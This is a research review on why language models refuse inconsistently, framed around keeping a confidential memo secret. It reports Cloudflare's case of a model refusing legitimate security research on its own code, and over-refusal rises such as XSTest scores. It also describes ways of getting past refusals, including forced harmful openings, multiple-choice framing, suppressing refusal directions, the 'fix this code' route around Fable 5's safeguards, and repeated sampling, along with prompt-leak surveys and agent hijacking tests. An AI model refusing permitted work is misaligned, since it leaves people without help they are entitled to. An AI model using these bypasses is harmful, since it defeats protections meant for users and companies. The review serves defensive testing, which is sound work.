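A model that refuses a request for the Leeds memo on one run may answer it on the next. Researchers can trace how such differences arise in open models because they can read and change the numbers these models compute at each step. The evidence is causal if changing a number, or a word in the reply, changes the outcome, and correlational if a measurement only predicts the outcome. Almost all of this research uses harmful requests, so applying it to confidential documents involves some conjecture.

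### The first few tokens of a reply

Many models begin most of their refusals with the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test whether the opening matters, they used the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when they forced each reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

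Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from almost zero to more than 50%. The requests and the models stayed the same, so this is causal evidence that the opening strongly influences the rest of the reply.

Safety training also seems to act mainly on these first tokens. At each position in a set of harmful answers, Qi and colleagues measured how far the chat model's probabilities differed from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

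D = Σ_v P_chat(v | h) × log(P_chat(v | h) / P_base(v | h))

D is zero when each token has the same probability under both models. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model behaves much like the untrained one. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because people who write training examples rarely start to answer a harmful request and then refuse, so the model has few chances to learn to do so.

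The probability that a model will open with a particular phrase is an imperfect predictor of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured how likely Llama 3.2 3B was to open its response with "I can't", which begins about 88% of its refusals. When a refused prompt was paired with an answered one, this probability was higher for the refused prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though the result is correlational.

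Starting with a refusal may also be less effective at protecting a secret than at preventing harmful instructions. Replies that begin "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to explain a crime, but a refusal can easily include the password itself, as happened in some of the password tests.

### How a small shift becomes a different outcome

Suppose that a reply to a request for the memo can begin in only two ways, "I can't" or "The memo", and let g be the raw score of the first minus the raw score of the second. At temperature 1, the probability of the refusal opening is

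p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Suppose also that 2% of the replies that begin "I can't" disclose the closing date, and 80% of those that begin "The memo". A user then rewords the request in a way that lowers g by 0.5:

| Starting point | g | Replies that begin "I can't" | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0 → −0.5 | 50% → 37.8% | 41% → 50.6% |
| Strong preference for refusal | 5 → 4.5 | 99.3% → 98.9% | 2.5% → 2.9% |

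The same shift adds almost ten percentage points to the disclosure rate at even odds but about a third of a point at g = 5, because the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to less than 0.007. A large enough shift still matters far from even odds. For example, lowering g from 5 to 2 raises the share of replies that begin "The memo" from 0.7% to 11.9%. At temperature 0, the opening changes only when g crosses zero.

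This would explain why most prompts in Larsen's experiment gave steady results while a minority flipped often. But Larsen did not measure the scores of the opening tokens, so the explanation is conjecture.

There is direct evidence that one kind of rewording changes how a model's reply begins. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked two small models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each in open and multiple-choice form. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the open questions in most of ten runs, but almost always chose a letter when the same questions came with options. The instruction to answer with a letter caused the change, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

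Epifantsev and colleagues then switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that most favoured the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal token rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect was modest in Llama and weaker in Qwen3 8B.

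The multiple-choice test also used only the first token of each reply, so a reply that gave a letter and then declined to say more would count as an answer. Even so, a company that checks confidentiality with multiple-choice questions may measure refusal rates very different from those its users would see.

### Recognising a request and refusing it

Before the first token appears, the model has already processed the whole prompt. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other:

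r = mean(activations on harmful prompts) − mean(activations on harmless prompts)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 open chat models had a direction in its space of possible activations that affected whether it refused. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones.

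These results are causal evidence about whether a model refuses, but they are less conclusive about when the refusal is determined. Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from tokens that come before the reply, which suggests that the outcome is largely determined by then, but they also applied their changes at the reply tokens.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later separated refusing a request from judging it to be harmful. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Some harmful prompts that the model answered still clustered with the harmful ones at the end of the instruction, so the model had apparently represented them as harmful but answered anyway.

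Clusters are correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked it whether the instruction could cause harm. Shifting the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary pointed out that "no" is also a word a model might use to refuse, so the refusal direction could be promoting words of that kind without making the model decline anything. The researchers accepted that the direction may work in this shallow way. The experiment still supports a separate signal for harmfulness, but it doesn't establish what the refusal direction represents.

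That signal can persist after the model has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it at later points in harmful replies, and read the activations there. The activations distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the deeper into the reply the marker was inserted.

Models probably have more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or declining a question that lacks necessary details. These directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

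Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues do not claim that their interventions establish the mechanism that normally causes a model to refuse.

None of the 11 kinds was a refusal to reveal what a developer had marked as confidential. A plant closure is not harmful in the usual sense, so a model guarding the Leeds memo may rely on a signal other than harmfulness to recognise the protected topic. If recognition and refusal are separate in this case too, rewording could cause a leak in two ways. The model might fail to recognise that a question about "the northern sites" is about the memo, or it might recognise this and answer anyway. These faults would need different fixes, and a tester who sees only the reply can't tell which one occurred.

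### Sensitivity and threshold

Developers train chat models both to help users and to refuse certain requests. These aims can conflict, and a similar conflict arises when an assistant must help users while keeping a memo confidential. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions, separates two reasons a model might refuse more often. The model may have become better at telling which requests to refuse (higher sensitivity), or it may refuse on weaker evidence that it should (a lower threshold).

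Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that the model refuses more of both.

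Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures on 13 models. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, with eight kinds of prompt (some put refusing first, others answering) at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named a priority, an explicit one stated when it applied, and the third level added a default for uncertain cases. The last two columns below convert the average d′ and c back into refusal rates for a model with exactly those values:

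| System prompt | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with a default | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

Clearer prompts made the models refuse more, but there was no reliable sign that they made the models better at choosing what to refuse. The kind of prompt also affected the threshold for refusing (c) more than sensitivity (d′), accounting for 29% of the variation in c and 8% of that in d′ that remained after allowing for the model and the level of clarity. All 13 models had a lower threshold when prompts put refusing first than when they put answering first.

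Only the system prompt changed, so this is causal evidence about its effect on behaviour. The threshold summarises that behaviour, and the study did not look for it inside the models. The estimates are rough for the three most capable models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received only 28 to 30 requests each. A small judge model, given only the replies, classed about a third of them as requests for clarification, which the calculation counts as non-refusals.

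If the result carries over to secrets, a more explicit confidentiality instruction would protect the memo better but would also make the model refuse more questions about the new warehouse, which staff are allowed to discuss. A developer who tests only questions about the closure would notice only the better protection.

The threshold account also fits the example with two opening tokens. A lower threshold would raise g for every request but would mostly change the outcome for requests near even odds. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not vary the user's wording, so the idea that it works in the same way as a system prompt is conjecture. A tester could check by trying each phrasing on both protected and permitted topics. A phrasing has raised the threshold if it reduces refusals equally for both, and has lowered the sensitivity if it reduces refusals only for protected topics.

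### Rounding at temperature zero

Batching can change a reply even at temperature 0 because it can change the order in which numbers are added, and rounding makes that order matter. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

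The company then replaced the standard calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong causal evidence that batching produced the variation. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time taken to produce 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42, although the company had not fully optimised its code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode, built on this work, for another program that runs language models.

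Rounding differences can come from hardware as well as batching. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change a model's replies. A developer who moves an assistant to new hardware may therefore get different replies from the same model, even at temperature 0.

Because rounding matters only at near ties, a shift of 0.01 in g can change the opening when g is 0.005 but not when g is 5. The question about Feynman involved no refusal, and the replies to it diverged only well after the opening. Larsen's flips at temperature 0 are consistent with near ties in the opening, but this does not show that batching caused them.

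A long reply also has more places where a near tie can occur. Two accounts of the memo could begin identically and diverge hundreds of tokens later, so that only one mentions March. No experiment described here has tested this for protected information.

### Reasoning before the reply

When a model reasons before it replies, its first tokens belong to the reasoning rather than the answer, but the outcome can still depend on them. Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose earlier test held whole passages of reasoning fixed, also looked for the point where the outcome is settled. They chose 32 prompts for each of two models, using only prompts where different passages of reasoning had led to different outcomes. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model complete the rest ten times from each point.

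The first sentence of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning often determined whether it complied. On a prompt asking for help with identity theft, its average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98 out of 1 when the reasoning opened by treating the request as a problem for the model to work out, and 0 when it opened by noting that someone was asking for this. With the same two opening sentences, a second DeepSeek model scored 1.00 and 0.13.

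Yamaguchi and colleagues forced the model to use each sentence, so the evidence is causal. But they chose prompts with mixed outcomes, so the results do not show how common such prompts are. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually during the reasoning, perhaps because of that model's safety training or larger size.

The first token of a model's reasoning can influence whether it refuses, but does not fully determine the outcome. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two DeepSeek models usually began their reasoning with a word such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. Forcing them to begin with a single safety-related token cut the rate of harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

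Yang and colleagues tested whether position matters for a cue like "Safety", or whether the cue draws on the model's safety rules wherever it appears. They trained an artificial token to make replies safer and placed it either at the front of the user's prompt or just before the reasoning. In the larger model, 41.9% of replies were harmful with the token at the front and 2.2% with it before the reasoning. Position therefore made a difference, at least for a token trained in this way.

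Reasoning can also enlarge the effect of rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume that reasoning before answering will make a model treat a request for the memo more consistently.

### Training for steadier refusals

If safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply, one remedy is to extend it further. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin as harmful answers and turn into refusals. This often made the model more resistant to methods that get past the opening, including repeated random sampling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared another training method with a standard one in three models. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to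 9.0 on average between the 20th and 100th tokens.

Deeper training could be especially useful for protecting secrets, because a model can reveal a confidential closing date anywhere in a reply. But these methods trained models to avoid harmful text, which is much the same for every user. A closing date is harmless in itself, so the model has to use the system prompt to determine that it must not disclose the date.

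*HARC* (2026) strengthens the link between recognising harm and refusing by training models to keep the harmfulness and refusal directions together in both the prompt and the reply. It balanced safety, ability and willingness to answer better than six other methods. This supports the idea that failures can arise when the two directions separate, although no equivalent method exists yet for confidentiality.

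Some safety gains come partly from a lower threshold for refusing. The artificial token that Yang and colleagues trained cut the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful replies from 49.2% to 4.8%, but it also raised the model's over-refusal score on XSTest from 13.2% to 37.2%. An assistant with a similar change might guard the memo well but turn away many people with legitimate questions.

Developers can also make refusals steadier without retraining. Howard and colleagues built a method that first generates the start of a reply at temperature 0. If the text begins like a refusal and continues as one, the method returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples a reply at the usual temperature. At a temperature of 2.0, this raised the share of refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, while adding only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical time for other replies. The method preserves whatever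 the model does at temperature 0, so it would not have prevented GPT-4 from disclosing the password in the password scene where it did so at that setting.

None of these methods involved training a model on several wordings of one request with the same outcome required for each, which a company with a confidential memo would want. Such training would penalise any difference between q(x) and q(x′), the disclosure rates for any two wordings, x and x′, and would also have to reward low values of both.

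## Reports from deployed models and applications

Companies and users who describe a surprising reply from a commercial product seldom say how many attempts they made. Their reports can show that an outcome is possible in a real product, with its filters and hidden instructions, but not how often it happens.

Reports that omit the number of attempts can also make rewording look more effective than it is. Suppose an assistant discloses the closing date in the Leeds memo in 1% of runs and refuses in the rest, whatever length the user requests. If 10,000 users ask for 200 words, about 100 will get the date. If the other 9,900 then ask for 2,000 words, about 99 will get it, and each can truthfully report that the model refused the short request and granted the long one. Hardly anyone will report the reverse, because the users who got the date with 200 words had no reason to try the longer request.

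### Cloudflare's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several reversals of this kind. The company used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic had supplied the model without the additional safeguards that generally available models have, so the refusals probably came from the model itself rather than from a separate classifier.

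In one case Cloudflare reports, the model refused to do vulnerability research on a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit. It answered differently when the request was framed differently. Cloudflare also reports that the same request can produce different outcomes on different runs.

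Cloudflare gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the changed environment or chance reversed the first refusal. The environment could have mattered, since a model working on a project may read files and settings unrelated to the task.

Cloudflare concludes that such refusals are real but not consistent enough to serve as "a complete safety boundary on their own", and that developers must add other safeguards before making such a model generally available. A few exceptions are enough to support this conclusion, even if their frequency and cause are unknown. The requests were legitimate research on Cloudflare's own code, so the model was wrong when it refused them.

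### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

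*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about the finding on 11 June. The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A US official told Axios that two federal agencies had found Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards insufficient (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

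The administration treated the result as a failure. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon had to be serious.

In an interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026), Moussouris called the behaviour "the model working as intended". She considered it correct because people who defend software need a model that can find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that several other models could review code in a similar way.

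Anthropic's position fell between these two. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that works only in specific circumstances. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called the behaviour a "borderline case", which the safeguards block as a precaution although it involves only routine defensive work. Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable had once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In late June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested.

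### Whether two requests are the same

The disagreement is partly about whether reviewing code and fixing it are the same request. The classifier policy that Anthropic published after Fable's return can treat them differently. It lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign. Looking for flaws that other tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers allow in many cases and block in many others. Refusing to review code but agreeing to fix it can therefore be consistent with the policy.

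However, as Kahn points out, a model has to find an unknown flaw before it can fix it. The corrected code then shows where the flaw was, so the two requests are much closer in what a reader can learn from the reply.

The same thing could happen with the Leeds memo. A user who can't get the closing date might ask the assistant to correct a draft staff rota for the year. If the assistant deletes every Leeds shift after March, it has disclosed the date. A tester who treats the two requests as separate tasks would record a proper refusal and miss the leak. It is better to compare the information each response reveals, because the company wants to control what the user learns, whatever the task.

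Chance may also have affected the Amazon result. Moussouris doesn't say how many times either request was run or whether the refusal came from Fable or from one of its classifiers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which suggests that some of the gain came from a lower threshold for refusing. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do such coding every day. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Testers who repeat a prompt therefore have to record which model replied, or they could mistake a switch between models for a change in one model's behaviour.

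### Leaks from commercial applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They took adversarial requests from public security collections and sent each one ten times to each application. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked system prompt content, and the share on each platform ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%.

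Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) found a similar figure in an earlier survey, in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

These figures are shares of applications, not of runs, so they don't give the chance that a single request succeeds. They also come from requests designed to extract the prompt, so ordinary users would presumably see far fewer leaks.

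In another respect, Yang and colleagues' count may be too low. They asked developers to confirm leaks where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies to a request had consistent content and two researchers agreed. A request that extracts the prompt in half of runs will reach seven out of ten only about 17% of the time. The rule therefore excludes many real but intermittent leaks along with invented prompts, although an application could still be counted because of another request.

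About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions against disclosure in their system prompts. This alone doesn't show whether the instructions helped, because there is no matching figure for the 136 applications that did not leak. The possibilities are limited, though:

| Applications without a leak that had an instruction | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
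| None of the 136 | 100% | 79% |
| 52% of them | 89% | 89% |
| All 136 | 80% | 100% |

Even in the case most favourable to the instructions, about four in five applications with such an instruction still leaked. This supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the instructions offer limited protection. The figure doesn't measure the instructions' effect, because developers who add them may also have more sensitive prompts or use different models.

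Most of the leaks would have done modest damage. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which could help a competitor copy it. Only 2.9% contained developers' personal details, such as home addresses. Access secrets, such as keys for other companies' services, appeared in 1.6%, which is still about 17 applications. One of these was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the system prompt.

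### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

OWASP advises developers to keep credentials out of the system prompt and store them in systems that the model can't directly access. The travel planner's model, for example, could generate a route request, and ordinary software could add the key and send the request to the mapping service. The key would never be in the model's input, so no prompt wording or random variation between runs could make the model repeat it.

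OWASP considers disclosure of the prompt less dangerous than the mistake of storing a secret there or relying on the model to decide who may do what. It gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who learns of the limit can't exceed it if the bank's payment software enforces it, but may be able to if only the chatbot does. Hiding the prompt's wording wouldn't solve this, because users can work out many of the rules by watching how the application responds.

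The model needs access to some secrets because certain users are entitled to ask about them. The company with the Leeds memo could have its software check each user's permissions and supply the memo only to authorised staff. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that require different levels of access, and giving each agent only the privileges it needs. It also recommends using an independent system to inspect the model's output. Such a system could miss a paraphrase of the memo, so withholding the memo from unauthorised users' sessions protects it better.

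### Telling real leaks from invented ones

Outsiders usually can't compare a suspected leak with the original, as a company can, and models sometimes invent the text they appear to disclose. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, written for the security company NCC Group, Selvi (2024) shows an input that at first fails to override an application's instructions but succeeds when repeated. He also warns that a model may invent a list of its previous instructions, which a tester could mistake for a leak. He advises testers to send the same input, or small variations of it, many times and then verify any success.

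Repeating a question helps distinguish copied text from invention, because a model that copies a fixed text tends to produce the same text each time, while an invented answer can vary. Suppose an outsider asks five times when the Leeds plant will close, and every reply names March. If the model were choosing months at random, the chance that the other four replies would match the first would be (1/12)⁴, about 1 in 21,000.

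But invented answers can also be consistent. If a model that had not seen the memo guessed March half the time, perhaps because many British companies end their financial year then, five replies would all name March about 3% of the time. A long, specific passage is much harder to reproduce by coincidence. For a short fact like a date, the company can ask the same question with the memo removed and see how often the model still gives that answer.

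Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used prompts they already knew to test whether agreement between extracted texts indicates that they are genuine. They extracted each prompt with several different requests and trained a program to estimate, from the agreement between the results, how much of each text was genuine. For most of the models they examined, more than 90% of the texts the program rated as very likely genuine were correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when nobody can compare the extracted text with the real prompt, as with most of the 41 commercial models in *Just Ask* by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), because it measures consistency rather than accuracy.

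In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss obtained a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5, which the model called the "Soul overview". Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss, who knew that earlier Claude models had invented parts of their system prompts, regenerated the reply ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed that the text was based on a real document the company had used to train the model.

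The repetitions had correctly suggested that the model was not inventing the text anew on each run. They couldn't show where the text came from, and it turned out not to be part of the system prompt. They also couldn't show that every sentence was right, because a model that has memorised a passage wrongly may repeat the same error ten times. Askell said that such extractions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate. Anthropic published a full version of more than 35,000 tokens in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The company was still revising the document when Weiss extracted it, so differences between the two texts may be later edits rather than mistakes by the model.

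## The statistics of one test and many

If requests for a 200-word and a 2,000-word account of the Leeds memo both have a disclosure rate of 30%, then 21% of users who try each once will get a leak from only the longer request, as calculated earlier. Another 21% will get one from only the shorter request, 9% from both, and 49% from neither. So 42% of users will see a difference between two requests that carry the same risk.

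### How many runs a comparison needs

A tester can guard against such false alarms by running each wording n times and comparing the shares that leak. The number of runs depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q(1 − q) + q′(1 − q′)] / (q − q′)²

Here q and q′ are the two disclosure rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are equal (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). To tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%, the tester needs

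n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430 runs of each wording.

| Disclosure rates | Runs of each wording |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | about 17 |
| 30% and 50% | about 90 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The formula is only a rough guide for results as small as 17. Most of these numbers far exceed the one to ten runs Larsen recommends for finding a prompt's usual label.

### Repeated attempts and clean runs

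If each run leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that k runs all stay clean is (1 − q)^k. The chance of success within k attempts, meaning at least one leak, is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

If a model discloses protected information in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 independent attempts is 63%. The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299.

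The same reasoning shows what a tester can conclude from seeing no leaks. The highest rate that would still produce n clean runs 5% of the time satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05, so the upper limit on the disclosure rate, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
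| 300 | 1% |

A single run without a leak rules out almost no leak rate, since even a model that leaks 95% of the time passes one run in twenty.

The limit applies only to the wording and set-up the tester used, and it assumes the judge catches every leak. If the judge misses half of them, the limit after 300 clean labels is 2% rather than 1%. The runs must also be independent. Runs at temperature 0 mostly repeat one reply, so 300 of them are weak evidence about a product that runs at temperature 1.

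### When some requests leak far more than others

The formula for k attempts applies to a single prompt, and it can give a badly wrong answer when a tester applies it to an average over many prompts. Suppose a company has 100 memos with an average disclosure rate of 1%. If every memo leaks in 1% of runs, about 63 of them will have leaked after 100 attempts on each. If one memo always leaks and the rest never do, only that memo will have leaked, however many attempts users make.

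The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a large difference between one attempt and many in agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five malicious tasks included sending an outsider the user's two-factor authentication code and emailing out the largest files in the user's cloud drive. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

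If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average success rate would have risen to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore almost never work. For example, if five attacks had success rates of 90%, 90%, 80%, 25% and 0% on a single attempt, their average would be 57%, and it would rise to 80% over 25 attempts.

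Heverin's results show the same pattern. GPT-4o failed to refuse 71 of the reworded requests (4.37%). If every original request had that chance on each of its 25 rewordings, GPT-4o would have failed to refuse 1 − 0.9563^25 = 67% of them at least once. It did so for only 18 of the 65 (27.7%), about four times each on average. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 74%, but Heverin observed 31.8%.

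This shortfall must come from differences between the requests, because differences between rewordings would have the opposite effect. If a request's 25 rewordings had unequal chances with the same average, the request would be more likely to escape at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single rate with a spread of rates. They assume that the rates for different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). For large k, the share of requests that succeed within k attempts is then approximately

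1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is small, many requests have rates close to zero, and the share rises slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the average rate is 9%:

| Attempts | Every request at 9% | Rates spread around 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
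| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% |

The method used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates over 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Success rates rise with more attempts, and attackers can exploit this by automating many attempts and keeping any that succeed.

### Request, wording, run and judge

A test score depends on which requests, wordings, runs and judges happen to go into it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from each stage of a test. A simplified version of this approach, for N requests, V wordings of each, R runs of each wording and J judges who label every reply, is

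Var(score) = σ²_request / N + σ²_wording / (N × V) + σ²_run / (N × V × R) + σ²_judge / J

Each σ² is the variance from one source. R appears only in the run term, so running the same wordings more times doesn't change the other three terms.

The request term matters only when the score is meant to describe requests outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A company can ignore the request term if it cares only about 20 particular memos, but it needs the term to predict leaks from future memos.

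Two tests with the same average can also have very different sources of variance. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored about 83%. On problems about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, scores varied less from question to question, but the models answered each question less consistently.

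To see why repetition can't replace rewording, suppose that half of all phrasings of the 200-word request disclose in 10% of runs and the other half in 50%. As in the earlier example with these rates, the average is 30%, and the variance is 0.04 between wordings and 0.17 between runs of the same wording. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the tester's estimate and the true average, then depends on how the tester uses the runs:

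| Wordings | Runs of each | Wording term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 46 points |
| 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.0017 | 20 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.000017 | 20 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.0017 | 7.5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 4.6 points |

A tester who runs one wording 10,000 times will measure that wording's rate very precisely, but whether the rate is 10% or 50%, it will be 20 points away from the 30% average across wordings.

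Relying on a single judge causes the same problem, because adding prompts doesn't correct for a judge that is too strict. On the same Llama 3.1 8B replies, Larsen found a flip rate of 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. Messing tested 95% confidence intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, and took the average over three judges and five versions of their instructions as the true value. With one judge and one version, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. More data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on that one judge's results.

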